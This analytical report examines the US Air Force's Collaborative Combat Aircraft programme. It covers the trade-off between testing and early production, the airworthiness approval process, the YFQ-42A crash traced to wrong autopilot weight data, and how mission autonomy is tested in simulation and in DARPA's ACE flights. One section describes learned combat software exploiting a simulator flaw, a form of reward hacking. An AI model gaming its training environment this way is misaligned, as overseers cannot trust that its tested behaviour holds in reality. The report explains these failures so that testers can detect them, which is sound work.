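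The crash is good evidence for flying prototypes hard. It injured nobody, the remedy was a software change, and an exercise with the YFQ-44A went ahead that same week. However, it provides very little evidence about whether to order production aircraft early, because the fault appeared before the order. The fault was also easy to notice. A crack that takes 500 flying hours to grow, or a tactic that fails only against a skilled opponent, could easily go undetected in eight or ten months of prototype flying.

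The best argument for Helfrich's position is that the slow method has not been safe either. GAO found that 43 major programmes took an average of about 11 years to reach initial operational capability. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) reports that the Space Force terminated OCX, a ground system for controlling GPS satellites, in April 2026 after over 13 years and more than $7 billion. A long schedule gives testers more time only if the programme office lets them start early. Speakers from the CCA programme told a 2026 forum of the AIAA, the American aerospace engineers' institute, that long, linear schedules could not keep pace with technologically advanced adversaries.

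On 7 November 2025, five months before the crash, the Secretary of Defense ordered the Pentagon to turn its acquisition system into a "Warfighting Acquisition System" that puts fast delivery first. GAO lists the main methods as rebuilding the industrial base, empowering the workforce and allowing more flexibility. A second memorandum that month abolished the joint system for setting weapon requirements. The CCA schedule predates these reforms, as the Air Force announced its target for a production decision in April 2024, but the service now presents the programme as an example of them.

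With more flexible requirements, a programme office can drop a feature that is not ready instead of holding up everything else, but it can also lower a requirement just after a test has shown that the aircraft fails to meet it. Outsiders can tell which has happened only if the office keeps a dated record of each change and the reason for it.

The House Armed Services Committee has pushed in the same direction. In an amendment to its fiscal 2026 defence bill, it expected full-scale production "as soon as possible" after successful flight demonstrations, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Wants USAF to Lay Out Plan for Full-Scale Production*. A flight demonstration is much easier to pass than a combat-realistic test.

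### What a late fault costs

Whether test risk is worth accepting depends mostly on how many aircraft have been built when a fault appears and how hard each one is to fix. The numbers in the following example are invented.

Suppose the Air Force buys 150 aircraft, and a test shows that a fitting inside the wing is too weak. Installing a stronger one on the production line adds $100,000 to the cost of each aircraft. Replacing the weak one in a finished aircraft takes a month and costs $1.6 million, because mechanics have to open the wing. The workshop can hold five aircraft at a time.

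| Aircraft built when the fault appears | Refits | Changes on the line | Total cost | Time to refit them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $15 million | $15 million | None |
| 30 | $48 million | $12 million | $60 million | 6 months |
| 120 | $192 million | $3 million | $195 million | 24 months |

Suppose that finishing the tests before starting production would cost $100 million in idle factories and staff. A fault found after 30 aircraft have been built costs $45 million more than the same fault found before production, so starting early saves money if the tests find no more than two such faults. After 120 aircraft, the extra cost is $180 million per fault, so even one fault costs more than waiting would have.

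Even $180 million is only 4% of the price of 150 aircraft at $30 million each, so a government in a hurry might reasonably pay it. The two years of refits are a bigger problem, particularly if several faults appear in succession. Some of the aircraft would be in a workshop during the period for which the Air Force had bought them early.

Correcting a software fault, by contrast, costs almost the same however many aircraft the factory has built, because engineers write and test the correction once and then load it onto every aircraft. This is an advantage for CCA, where much of the performance comes from software. But the advantage disappears if the software needs a faster computer, more cooling or another antenna. The Air Force awarded the aircraft contracts about a year before it plans to choose the main software supplier, so it could discover such a need after the first aircraft are complete.

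The first lot will probably be small enough to limit the damage from late testing. The Air Force asked for $996.5 million to start buying CCAs in fiscal 2027, DefenseScoop reported. At $30 million each, that would pay for about 33 aircraft if none of it went to spares or ground equipment. But the Air Force wants more than 150 by the end of the decade, and DefenseScoop later reported a plan to field 500 by 2032. If production rises faster, each month of late testing puts more aircraft at risk.

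### Evidence from other programmes

The broadest evidence on fast programmes is GAO's July 2026 assessment of the "middle tier of acquisition", a rapid route that programmes should complete within five years. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of the 40 programmes on this route began with immature technologies. GAO measures maturity on a nine-level scale and generally treats level 7, roughly a prototype that works in realistic conditions, as the minimum. Some programmes started at level 3 or 4, closer to a laboratory experiment. Of the eight still on the route, seven have technologies that remain immature.

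By contrast, the F-15EX, a new version of an old fighter, started at level 7 or higher and reached full-rate production within five years. GAO recommended that rapid programmes begin only with mature technologies or develop the immature ones separately, and the Pentagon agreed.

These figures do not show that CCA is immature. GAO did not assess it individually, its portfolio figures exclude classified programmes, and the Space Force accounts for nearly half the spending on the rapid route. The CCA airframes seem closer in maturity to the F-15EX than to a laboratory experiment. The mission autonomy is less mature, and the Air Force is buying it separately, which is close to what GAO recommends. But separate contracts do not remove the aircraft's dependence on the mission software, because an aircraft that arrives before it is useful for little besides testing and training.

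GAO's June report gives examples of the Pentagon buying equipment before proving its design. The Army bought nearly 10,000 augmented-reality headsets in two versions that did not meet soldiers' needs, and most will go into storage. The Navy committed more than $3.4 billion to six frigates before their basic design was complete, and later stopped work on four. Leading companies, by contrast, review the case for a product at least every six months and hold back the largest sums until they have validated a design with the minimum useful features. The CCA software competition, with its two six-month rounds, resembles this practice, but the aircraft contracts will do so only if the Air Force is willing to delay or shrink a production lot after a bad test.

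GAO also found eight programmes that had delayed events such as the start of operational testing without officially delaying initial capability by a similar amount. Testers then have to do the same work in less time or leave some of it out. The promise of 150 CCA aircraft by the end of the decade could put testers under the same pressure.

F-35 production ran ahead of the aircraft's software. The newest hardware standard, Technology Refresh 3, includes new main computers, memory and cockpit displays. Its first software was mostly supposed to reproduce what older F-35s could already do. It worked so badly that finished aircraft went into storage, and the programme then disabled some combat functions to make the software more stable. The services began accepting aircraft with this reduced version. By the end of September 2025 they had received 158 aircraft built to the new standard, about as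 many as the Air Force wants in total from CCA Increment 1. DOT&E reported that none of the 158 was combat-capable.

Software development for the older F-35s also went slowly. The programme planned three iterations of one release but needed at least 13. It had meant to field the release in March 2023 but had not done so by the end of fiscal 2025.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to CCA, because the F-35 is far more complicated and CCA's standard interface should make its software easier to change. As with the F-35, though, the aircraft are being produced before their main software is finished, and a standard interface does not ensure that the software will be finished on time.

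The MQ-25, the US Navy's carrier-based uncrewed tanker, went into production after even less flying than the CCA. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that the first developmental aircraft flew in April 2026 and that the Navy approved the start of production in May. Boeing had flown a demonstrator since 2019 and used it to refuel another aircraft in 2021, but the demonstrator lacked features of the later aircraft. The Navy had chosen Boeing in 2018, so even a slow programme can overlap testing with production. It is too early to know whether this overlap will prove costly for the MQ-25.

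### Choosing what can wait

The retrofit example suggests an order for the remaining tests. Those most likely to force hardware changes should come before the Air Force orders many aircraft. They include tests of structural strength and fatigue, weapon bays, antennas, cooling and spare computing power. Tests of tactics and pilots' displays can come later, because software changes can usually fix the problems they find, but they still have to come before a combat unit relies on the aircraft.

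The Air Force could tie orders to test results, since the contracts cover three lots and it has not announced the size of any of them. Helfrich told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the orders would depend partly on how well each company delivers "capability at speed and scale", which rewards fast production. Making the second lot also conditional on specific test results would give both companies a reason to finish the difficult tests early.

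Buying two types of aircraft also reduces the risk, because the Air Force can order more of one if the other has a serious fault. But the Air Force plans to choose one main supplier of mission autonomy for both types, so a fault in that company's software could ground the whole fleet.

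## Clearing the aircraft to fly

A programme office can postpone many tests, but the U.S. Air Force's policy directive *Airworthiness* (2025) requires an airworthiness approval before an aircraft's first flight for the service. It also requires the office that assesses airworthiness to be independent enough of the programme to judge objectively. The one exception is that military commanders may still fly a mission if a timely assessment is not feasible, provided they take prudent steps to reduce the risk.

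### From configuration to flight release

The U.S. Air Force's *Airworthiness* (2024), a 2022 instruction with later amendments, sets out the process. The service issued a new edition on 30 June 2025, according to the Air Force Test Center's *Airworthiness* (2025), so some details may have changed.

The programme's chief engineer first describes the aircraft's configuration and intended use. The configuration is the exact set of parts and software versions, and for an uncrewed aircraft it includes the control station on the ground. The chief engineer also writes a plan listing the approvals the programme will need and the sources of evidence for each. The airworthiness authority must approve this plan before the contract is awarded.

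Next, the chief engineer chooses the criteria that the aircraft must meet, mostly from a Pentagon handbook called MIL-HDBK-516. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Airworthiness Certification Criteria* (2014), the handbook's edition C, covers structures, propulsion, software and system safety, among other subjects. Edition D replaced it on 29 May 2026, according to Dayton Aerospace's *USAF Publishes MIL-HDBK-516D, Airworthiness Certification Criteria* (2026), a notice from an American consultancy. The new edition separates the checks that engineers must finish before flight testing from those that can wait until operational testing or service. That should help a programme in a hurry decide what it can safely postpone.

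MIL-HDBK-516C was still in force when the YFQ-42A crashed in April 2026. Dayton Aerospace's *Preparing for MIL-HDBK-516D* (2025) predicted that existing contracts would stay on C and new ones would use D, with no mixing of the two. The Air Force awarded the CCA production contracts 19 days after D appeared, so the production aircraft may have to meet a different edition from the prototypes.

The chief engineer then writes a compliance report, matching evidence to each criterion and stating whether the aircraft meets it. The airworthiness authority's own specialists check these claims. They expect a prototype to fail some criteria, and they treat each failure as a possible hazard. The programme manager must either remove the hazard or find an official with the authority to accept the risk.

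Engineers determine who that official is by rating how bad the accident would be and how likely it is, using the matrix in the U.S. Air Force's *Airworthiness Risk Assessment and Acceptance* (2020). Under the Pentagon's standard version, a catastrophic hazard is a high risk if it is likely to occur at some time in an aircraft's life. It is a serious risk if it is unlikely but possible, and a medium risk if it is so improbable that engineers can assume it will never happen. High risks normally go to the service's acquisition chief, serious ones to the executive in charge of a group of programmes, and the rest to the programme manager.

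"Catastrophic" covers any accident that could kill someone or cost $10 million or more. A CCA probably costs more than that, so losing one in the desert with nobody hurt gets the same severity rating as a death. An official who signs for a "high" risk may therefore be accepting the possible loss of a prototype, which could be sensible, or a danger to bystanders, which is much harder to justify. The paperwork should list these two risks separately.

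In April 2024 the Air Force cut the number of these decisions. Previously, acquisition officials had to accept risks several times during a test campaign. Now they accept the design's inherent risks once, before first flight, and the test organisation handles the risks of individual tests. Engineers continue to assess the aircraft, but the Air Force wants their work "to inform, rather than interrupt, the test campaign". The programme office must report any new high risk to the acquisition chief immediately. This saves time, but officials make the main decision before they have any flight evidence, so the process depends heavily on engineers reporting what they find later.

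Finally, the airworthiness authority issues an approval. A mature design gets a type certificate. A prototype gets a military flight release, which lasts until a set date or event and usually restricts the aircraft to an approved test plan. For example, a release might allow one aircraft, with one version of its software, to fly below 15,000 feet and 300 knots inside a named range for 20 flights. Under the U.S. Air Force's *Airworthiness Approvals* (2022), a change to the documented configuration, restrictions or accepted risks requires a new approval. A programme office that wants to extend a release must list every serious accident since the last one, with its root cause and the state of the repairs.

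Programmes can also take shortcuts. Since September 2025, chief engineers at the test centre have been able to issue their own releases for test modifications that comply fully with the handbook. If engineers cannot reasonably complete a standard assessment and there is a compelling military need to fly, the airworthiness authority can issue a special release based on less evidence. The 2024 memorandum also describes separate routes for contractor-owned aircraft and for experiments. The Air Force has not said which route the YFQ-42A took.

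### With nobody aboard

Much of the work of clearing a crewed fighter to fly goes into keeping its crew alive. For an uncrewed jet, engineers can skip most of the handbook's sections on crew systems and passenger safety. The people at risk are those below the jet and in other aircraft nearby.

Range safety officers estimate the danger on the ground by multiplying the chance of a crash, the area the wreckage would hit and the number of people in that area. Suppose the chance of a crash is 1 in 1,000 per flight and the wreckage covers 5,000 square metres. Over desert with one person for every two square kilometres, the expected rate is about one casualty per 400,000 flights. Over a suburb with 2,000 people per square kilometre, it is one per 100 flights. The same aircraft is therefore 4,000 times safer for bystanders over the desert, which is why an immature prototype can reasonably fly there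 but not over a town.

This reasoning works only if the aircraft stays over the desert. If a jet flying at 250 metres per second and a height of 10 kilometres loses engine power and tumbles, it takes about 45 seconds to reach the ground and could travel 11 kilometres forward in that time, ignoring air resistance. If the safety officer needs five seconds to react, the aircraft covers a further 1.25 kilometres, so the officer has to act while it is still at least 12 kilometres inside the boundary. An aircraft that keeps gliding after its engine stops could go much further.

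A broken data link makes this harder, because the operator can no longer turn the aircraft around. Engineers program a response in advance, such as climbing to regain the signal, circling at a safe point and then flying home to land. They also choose how long the aircraft waits before it reacts. If it waits one second, every brief dropout will interrupt the test, but if it waits 30 seconds, it may fly 7.5 kilometres in the wrong direction. The right response also depends on when the link breaks, since an aircraft that has just left the runway lacks the height and time to circle.

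Flight termination is the last resort. A safety officer sends a command that shuts down the engine, or moves the control surfaces so that the aircraft comes down quickly in a predictable place. The receiver needs its own power supply and antenna, and it must work without the flight computer, which may be the part that has failed. Engineers also have to prevent accidental triggering, which would destroy a healthy aircraft.

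The airworthiness of these systems depends partly on the command link and ground equipment. NATO's *Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Systems Airworthiness Requirements* has separate parts on the command link and the control station, as well as the usual ones on structure and engine. Australia's military aviation regulator, DASA, proposed rules for assessing ground risk in *Major update to DASR UAS* (2025), after a review found the existing regulation of uncrewed aircraft insufficient.

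An uncrewed prototype also lacks a test pilot who can feel an unusual vibration, smell smoke or take over from a faulty autopilot. Sensors and telemetry can do some of the pilot's work, but only for problems that engineers thought to measure. Pilots are at risk again once a CCA does its intended job of flying beside a crewed fighter. An autopilot that is safe enough to fly alone over the desert may not be safe enough to fly next to an F-22.

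### What ground tests can catch

Before the first flight, test crews drive the aircraft along the ground. Slow taxi tests check the brakes, steering, navigation and data link, and show whether the electronics overheat while the aircraft waits in the sun. In fast taxi tests, the aircraft accelerates towards take-off speed and then stops. These runs can expose a faulty airspeed sensor, weak brakes or a tendency to swerve. But they reveal little about how the aircraft will handle in the air, because the wheels still support and steady it.

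Engineers test the flight software on a hardware-in-the-loop rig, which connects the real flight computer, and sometimes the motors that move the control surfaces, to a computer that simulates the rest of the aircraft. The flight computer sends a command, the simulator calculates how the aircraft would move, and the rig returns the sensor readings that this movement would produce. This cycle repeats many times a second. Engineers can simulate a broken link, a frozen sensor or a fuel tank draining unevenly, and repeat the same emergency a hundred times without risking an aircraft.

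The rig is good at finding software crashes, slow responses, wiring mistakes and badly handled sensor failures. It is much worse at finding errors in what the engineers believe about the aircraft, because they usually build the simulation from the same beliefs. If the simulator and the autopilot both take the aircraft's weight from one faulty file, their values will match and the simulated flight will go well.

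### Widening the flight envelope

The first release allows only a small part of the flight envelope, and each extension needs evidence from earlier flights. Flutter, one of the main dangers, is a vibration in which the airflow feeds energy into a bending wing or tail, and it can break the structure within seconds. To check for it, the crew flies at a steady speed, shakes the wing with a quick movement of the control surfaces, and measures the damping, which is how fast the vibration dies away.

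Suppose the damping is 5% at 400 knots, 4% at 450 and 2.5% at 500. It fell by one percentage point over the first step and by 1.5 over the second. If it falls by two over the next, it will be 0.5% at 550 knots, and at zero the vibration no longer dies away. The crew should increase speed in steps of perhaps ten knots, or stop until engineers understand why the damping is falling faster.

Test crews widen the other limits in similar steps. For tight turns, they compare strain gauge readings from the wing with the predicted loads. They fly slowly with the nose high to find where the aircraft begins to lose lift or control. They repeat some test points with different fuel and weapon loads, because weight and balance affect all the other limits. Five fuel levels, four weapon loads, ten speeds and six altitudes give 1,200 combinations, so crews fly the extreme cases and rely on calculation for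 many of those in between.

An autopilot can make this work easier because it repeats a manoeuvre more precisely than a human pilot, so the results are easier to compare. Crews can also fly a risky test point without endangering a pilot. But the autopilot is also being tested, and in a new design, a wrong value in it can cause an accident even at a speed and height the crew has flown many times before.

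### The YFQ-42A crash

On 6 April 2026, at about 1 p.m., a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after taking off from an airport that General Atomics owns in the California desert. The crash destroyed the aircraft but hurt nobody. In General Atomics' *Statement on YFQ-42A Flight Incident* (2026), a spokesman said that "established procedures and safeguards worked as intended" but did not specify which ones. The company stopped flying the type but continued ground tests.

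The Air Force and General Atomics investigated the crash together. According to General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026), they traced it to "an autopilot miscalculation for the weight and center of gravity of the aircraft". The company changed the software, and unnamed "technical authorities" endorsed the change. Defense One's *General Atomics resumes drone-wingman flights after mishap* reported that flights resumed on 20 May, while Aviation Week gave the date as 21 May, the day of the company's announcement.

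David Alexander, the president of General Atomics' aircraft business, told Aviation Week that the company's standard autopilot has flown close to 700,000 sorties and 9.3 million hours. Those sorties averaged about 13 hours each, on drones that do not manoeuvre hard. The YFQ-42A needed what he called "more of a fighter autopilot", which could make sharp turns without overloading the airframe. "We've only got like 43 flights on that autopilot," he said (Trimble, 2026, *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*). He gave the interview after flights had resumed, so it is unclear how many of the 43 came before the crash.

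The contrast helps to explain how an experienced company could make this mistake. Its long record is with a different control law and a different kind of flying, so very little of it applies to the new autopilot. 43 flights are also weak evidence about rare faults.

Colonel Helfrich, defending the Air Force's acceptance of test risk, told Defense One that "we pushed the envelope, identified a risk, learned from the data". This is an odd description of a crash just after take-off, since take-off is a routine part of every flight. It would fit better if the aircraft was carrying an unusual load or trying a new kind of departure, but neither Helfrich nor the company has said that it was.

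### How wrong mass data can defeat the autopilot

General Atomics has not explained how the miscalculation brought the aircraft down. But Trimble, who interviewed Alexander, described the new autopilot as a "non-linear inversion" design, and control theory suggests several ways this could have happened.

A simpler autopilot measures how far the aircraft is from the commanded attitude and moves the control surfaces in proportion, with settings that engineers tune for each speed and height. An inverting autopilot uses a mathematical model of the aircraft. The model predicts how the aircraft will move if the control surfaces are in a given position, and the software solves it backwards, starting with the required motion and calculating the position that should produce it. To raise or lower the nose, it calculates:

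*turning force needed from the tail = (pitch inertia × required pitch acceleration) − turning force predicted from the wing and body*

Pitch inertia is the aircraft's resistance to being turned nose-up or nose-down. If the model is accurate, the last term cancels the real effect of the wing and body, and the aircraft moves as commanded. One such control law can cover a wide range of speeds and manoeuvres, which makes it attractive for a fighter. But both terms depend on the aircraft's weight and how it is distributed.

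As an invented example, suppose the true centre of gravity is half a metre further back than the autopilot's figure. A gust raises the nose by one degree and adds 6,000 newtons of lift. In a stable aircraft, this extra lift acts behind the centre of gravity and turns the nose back down. Because the true centre of gravity is further back, the lift has less leverage, and its turning effect is 3,000 newton-metres weaker than predicted (6,000 × 0.5). The autopilot cancels the larger, predicted effect, which leaves 3,000 newton-metres pushing the nose up.

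With a pitch inertia of 20,000 kilogram square metres, that accelerates the nose upwards at about 8.6 degrees per second squared. If the autopilot's feedback corrects at 4 degrees per second squared for each degree of error, the nose keeps rising, which adds lift and makes the error worse. If the centre of gravity were wrong by 10 centimetres, the unwanted acceleration would be about 1.7 degrees per second squared, and the feedback would overcome it. Damping, which the example leaves out, would allow a somewhat larger error. An inverting autopilot can therefore fly well for dozens of flights with a small error in its mass data, then lose control when the error grows.

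If the inertia figure is too high, the autopilot moves the control surfaces too far with each correction. Because the sensors and motors also take a moment to respond, these overcorrections can make the aircraft swing back and forth, with each swing larger than the last.

A wrong weight in the autopilot could cause a crash even without any instability. An aircraft's minimum flying speed rises with the square root of its weight, so an aircraft that is 20% heavier than the autopilot's figure needs to fly about 10% faster. The autopilot might raise the nose too early or let the speed fall too low. Just after take-off, the aircraft is slow and close to the ground, so it may have only seconds to recover.

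Engineers can make such an autopilot more tolerant. Some designs use the aircraft's measured acceleration to correct the model's predictions. Others compare the calculated weight with an independent estimate and switch to a simpler control law if the two disagree. It is not public whether the YFQ-42A had either protection or whether the software change added one.

### Tests that might have found the fault

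The table is inference, since the published cause does not reveal how the error arose.

| Earlier test | How it might have exposed the fault | How it might have missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Weigh the aircraft with several loads of fuel and equipment, and compare the scales with the autopilot's figures | The two sets of figures would disagree | The error appeared only in a load that nobody weighed, or only once the aircraft was moving |
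| Fly the software on a rig whose simulator has its own weight data | The simulated aircraft would respond differently from the autopilot's prediction | The simulator and the autopilot used the same faulty data |
| Put deliberate weight and balance errors into a simulation | Engineers would learn how large an error the autopilot can survive | It would show the danger but not that the real figures were wrong |
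| Make a fast taxi run and lift the nose wheel | The nose would rise at an unexpected speed | The run used a different load, or the wheels hid the problem |
| Compare the autopilot's figures with the loading record before every take-off | The crew would cancel the flight | The loading record contained the same mistake |

The weighing test looks like the best candidate because it is cheap and needs no simulation. It would also have provided correct figures for the rig. The YFQ-42A had been flying since August 2025, so the error may have appeared only with a particular load or after a software change. If so, engineers would have needed to repeat the comparison for each new load and software version.

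Two groups of specialists may also have missed the fault because neither was responsible for it. An old edition of the U.S. Department of Defense handbook, *MIL-HDBK-516B*, puts the aircraft's mass properties under structures and its control functions under flight technology. With that division, one group can approve the weight records and another the control law without either checking the weight that the autopilot calculates.

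The public accounts leave out most of what an outside engineer would need to test these ideas. They omit the aircraft's load, the size of the error, the software version, and the height and speed at which control was lost. They also omit whether an operator tried to intervene or used a termination system, and which tests the corrected software passed before it flew. The Air Force ordered production aircraft four weeks after flights resumed, but outsiders still cannot tell whether the correction replaced one wrong calculation or made the autopilot better able to handle another. The difference will matter when the aircraft fires a missile, because the launch will suddenly change the aircraft's weight and balance.

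## Testing the mission software in simulation and on stand-in aircraft

An airworthiness approval provides little evidence that the mission autonomy will send the aircraft to the right place or turn it the right way when an enemy appears. Testers check this mostly in simulation, because flights are slow and expensive, and then use far fewer flights to check whether the simulation results were right.

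### From a written mission to a real flight

Suppose the software has to guard a patrol area 40 kilometres across. The numbers here are invented, but the order is the usual one.

1. Engineers and pilots write down the missions and conditions that the software must handle, such as up to four hostile jets, with or without a working data link. They define failure, for example leaving the area or coming within 500 feet of the crewed fighter. They also decide what the software should do when it meets something outside the list.
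2. They turn this description into scenarios. Each one sets the starting position, speed and fuel of every aircraft, plus a script of events, such as radar jamming after 40 seconds.
3. They run the scenarios in bulk simulation, where everything except the software is simulated. If a five-minute encounter takes 30 seconds to compute, 1,000 processors can run 2.88 million encounters a day.
4. They load the software onto the real mission computer and connect it to a hardware-in-the-loop rig, like the one for the autopilot. The rig runs in real time, so it manages at most 288 encounters a day.
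5. They fly the software on a stand-in aircraft, with perhaps ten encounters per flight.
6. They fly it on the CCA itself.

Engineers can do fewer runs at each successive step, but they also have to assume less. Tests on the rig, for example, can show that the aircraft's computer takes 0.3 seconds longer than an office server to choose a turn. At 250 metres per second, the aircraft travels 75 metres in that time.

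According to Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World* (2025), the company's software went through simulation, then hardware-in-the-loop testing, then supervised flight before it flew a modified F-16. To qualify, it had to kill its opponent in more than 90% of the engagements it began on the offensive and be killed in fewer than 10% of those it began on the defensive. It also had to stay above 10,000 feet and at least 1,000 feet from other aircraft. Pass marks like these stop a team from defining success after seeing the result. But a 90% kill rate means little unless we know how good the simulated opponent was.

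### Choosing the scenarios

Suppose testers describe each encounter by 13 conditions, such as weather, fuel and the number of enemies, and give each condition three settings. That makes 1,594,323 combinations. The rig would need about 15 years to run them all, and flying them all would take almost 160,000 flights at ten encounters per flight. The 1,000 processors could finish in about 13 hours, but only because three settings describe each condition so coarsely.

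A designed experiment tests a small subset of the possible combinations, often chosen to cover every pair of settings at least once, because many faults need only two conditions to coincide, such as a lost data link and low fuel. For the 13 conditions, 15 runs are enough, and the rig can do them in 75 minutes.

A smaller example shows how this works. Four conditions with three settings each make 81 combinations, but these nine runs include every possible pair.

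| Run | Hostile jets | Data link | Radar | Fuel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One | Clear | Working | Full |
| 2 | One | Intermittent | Jammed | Half |
| 3 | One | Lost | Failed | Low |
| 4 | Two | Clear | Jammed | Low |
| 5 | Two | Intermittent | Failed | Full |
| 6 | Two | Lost | Working | Half |
| 7 | Four | Clear | Failed | Half |
| 8 | Four | Intermittent | Working | Low |
| 9 | Four | Lost | Jammed | Full |

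A lost link, for example, occurs once with each number of enemies, each radar state and each fuel level. But the nine runs cover only 36 of the 108 possible combinations of three settings. If the software fails only when it faces four enemy jets while its link is lost and its fuel is low, this design will miss the fault.

The design also lets testers estimate the effect of each condition, because every setting appears three times. For example, they can compare the average score in the three low-fuel runs with the average in the three full-fuel runs. But with only nine runs, they cannot tell whether a poor score comes from low fuel or from the combinations of radar and data link used in those runs. More runs would separate these effects. For learned software, testers also need to repeat each row with small changes in distance, angle and timing, because a good result under one set of conditions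 is weak evidence that the software will perform well under slightly different ones.

Testers use random sampling to estimate how often the software will fail in service. They decide how common each condition is likely to be, draw scenarios in those proportions and count the failures. The estimate applies only to the mix they chose, and nobody knows what mix a future war would bring. Rare conditions are also tested few times. One that occurs in 1 in 100,000 encounters will appear about ten times in a million runs.

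In an adversarial search, a second program tries to make the software fail. It might start with an encounter in which the CCA passes 900 feet from the crewed fighter. It then makes the enemy turn two seconds earlier, which cuts the gap to 700 feet, so it keeps that change and tries another. After a few hundred attempts it may find an encounter with a gap of 450 feet, below the 500-foot limit. The method can find a rare failure far faster than random sampling, but it does not measure how often the failure would occur. Some of the failures it finds will be impossible in reality or caused by simulator errors. If a search finds no failures, there may still be some in encounters it did not try.

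Training can resemble this search. Shield AI's software trained in millions of simulated dogfights a day against a league of increasingly capable opponents. Testers should keep some opponents out of that league for testing, or they will learn only how well the software fights opponents it trained against.

### Accrediting the simulator

All these methods depend on the simulator. The Department of Defense manual *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024), in force since December 2024, sets rules for simulations whose results replace live data in operational testing. The service's operational test organisation decides whether to accredit a simulation for a particular use. It must set the acceptance criteria, including how much uncertainty it will tolerate, at the start of the process.

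As an invented example, the criterion might require the simulator to predict the smallest gap between two aircraft to within 50 feet on at least nine out of ten flights. Engineers predict the gap for each planned flight, the crew flies it, and the engineers compare the predicted and measured gaps and correct the simulator. The manual calls this loop "predict, live test, refine". If the flights all took place in clear air above 10,000 feet, they would support accreditation for formation flying in those conditions but not for missile evasion, because the manual forbids accreditation before validation is complete for the intended part of the operational envelope.

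Engineers also need to set aside some flights for checking the simulator after they adjust it. If they adjust it until it matches 20 flights, its agreement with those 20 is no longer independent evidence that it is accurate.

This work takes money, flight time and specialists, which programmes do not always provide. The Director, Operational Test and Evaluation's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) records that the office disapproved one test plan and one test master plan in fiscal 2025, both because there were too few resources to validate the simulations. The office's summary does not name the programmes. These disapprovals were few compared with the 87 test plans and 28 broader strategies it approved, but plans for validating simulations were also among its common reservations about the approved documents. It judged testing less than fully adequate in 10 of 26 evaluations, and poor simulation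 was one of the reasons.

The enemy is usually the hardest part of a simulation to validate. Engineers can check a model of their own aircraft by flying it, but they cannot get an adversary's newest missile to test. The office warns in *Test and Evaluation Resources*, a chapter of the same annual report, that rival powers develop weapons faster than the Pentagon develops validated models of them. Recent electronic warfare programmes for ships had only two threat models that the intelligence agencies had validated.

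### How learned software exploits a simulator

An error in the simulator is more dangerous when the software was trained in it. Suppose a programmer saves computing time by making the simulated missile correct its aim only twice a second. An aircraft that repeatedly reverses its turn at the right moment will always escape. No pilot would discover this, but a neural network that flies millions of engagements probably will, because training strengthens whatever scores well. A real missile that corrects its aim 100 times a second would hit an aircraft that tried the same maneuver.

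Ordinary validation could easily miss an error in the simulator. Comparing the simulator with flights by human pilots checks it only in the situations that humans get into, and the network may spend its time in others because the simulator is wrong there. Engineers therefore need to check the simulator against the manoeuvres the trained network actually flies, and to check it again after retraining.

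One remedy is to vary the simulator during training so that the network doesn't rely on exact values. Engineers might randomly change the aircraft's weight, drag and engine response by up to 10% in each engagement. *One Net to Rule Them All* (2025) describes a test of this method on small racing drones. The drones flew the course better as the variation fell from 30% to 10%, but with no variation they failed to pass through the gates. Too much variation seems to make a network cautious, while too little leaves it dependent on the simulator being accurate. The best amount for a jet could be quite different.

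Variation helps only with differences that engineers think to vary. In *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026), researchers trained a small aircraft's controller with up to 30% variation. Its inputs included the time since the engagement began. In the flight tests, the controller ran continuously while a human operator switched its control of the aircraft on and off. The elapsed time soon exceeded any value it had reached in training, and the aircraft behaved unpredictably. The simulator's physics did not cause the problem, and a ground rehearsal of the real test procedure, including the switching, might have exposed it.

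The same aircraft also swung its nose continually from side to side, both in the simulator and in flight. The researchers suspected that the network did this because it improved distance estimates. But the swinging continued when they gave the network a perfect simulated camera, which removed nearly all the error in its position estimates. Close agreement between simulation and flight is therefore evidence that the simulator is accurate, but the behaviour it predicts may still be bad.

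### Air Combat Evolution

The best known flight tests of learned combat software come from Air Combat Evolution, a programme of DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. The programme began with simulated dogfights called the AlphaDogfight Trials. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) reports that the eight finalists' software ranged from hand-written rules to networks that learned the whole task. DARPA chose dogfighting because human pilots must master its basic manoeuvres before moving on to more complicated missions.

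The software then moved to the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that the Air Force Test Pilot School has modified to imitate other aircraft. Safety pilots aboard could switch the software off, and a separate system monitored over 200 limits, according to The Air Current. In December 2022 the X-62A made 12 flights in 16 days against simulated opponents. DARPA shared the flights with an Air Force project on longer-range combat. The Air Force Research Laboratory reported that engineers could switch between the two projects' software in minutes, and could correct a program and fly it again within hours.

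The DARPA programme made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, according to DefenseScoop (2024). By the end, the software was dogfighting an F-16 flown by a human pilot. Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that the crews started with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to nose-to-nose attacks, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were little more than a second apart. The safety pilots never had to switch the software off during the dogfights.

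Over the 21 flights, the team also changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, an average of nearly 4,800 per flight, so the flights did not all test the same version. They are good evidence that a team can change learned software quickly and still fly it safely with a pilot ready to take over, but much weaker evidence about the reliability of any one version.

They provide even less information about whether the software fights well. Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) reports that officials declined to tell reporters how often the software beat the human pilot. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who ran the programme, said the purpose was to show that testers could safely test such software in air combat.

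The team found differences between simulation and flight, which DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) acknowledges without giving measurements. Shield AI described one example from early flights, in which its software closed on the other aircraft too aggressively to get a good gunshot. Pilots suggested limiting the closing speed according to the distance, engineers added that limit to the training, and the company reported an immediate improvement. The problem may have come from what the training rewarded as much as from the simulated physics. If so, a more accurate simulator alone would not have fixed it, and the team needed pilots to notice it.

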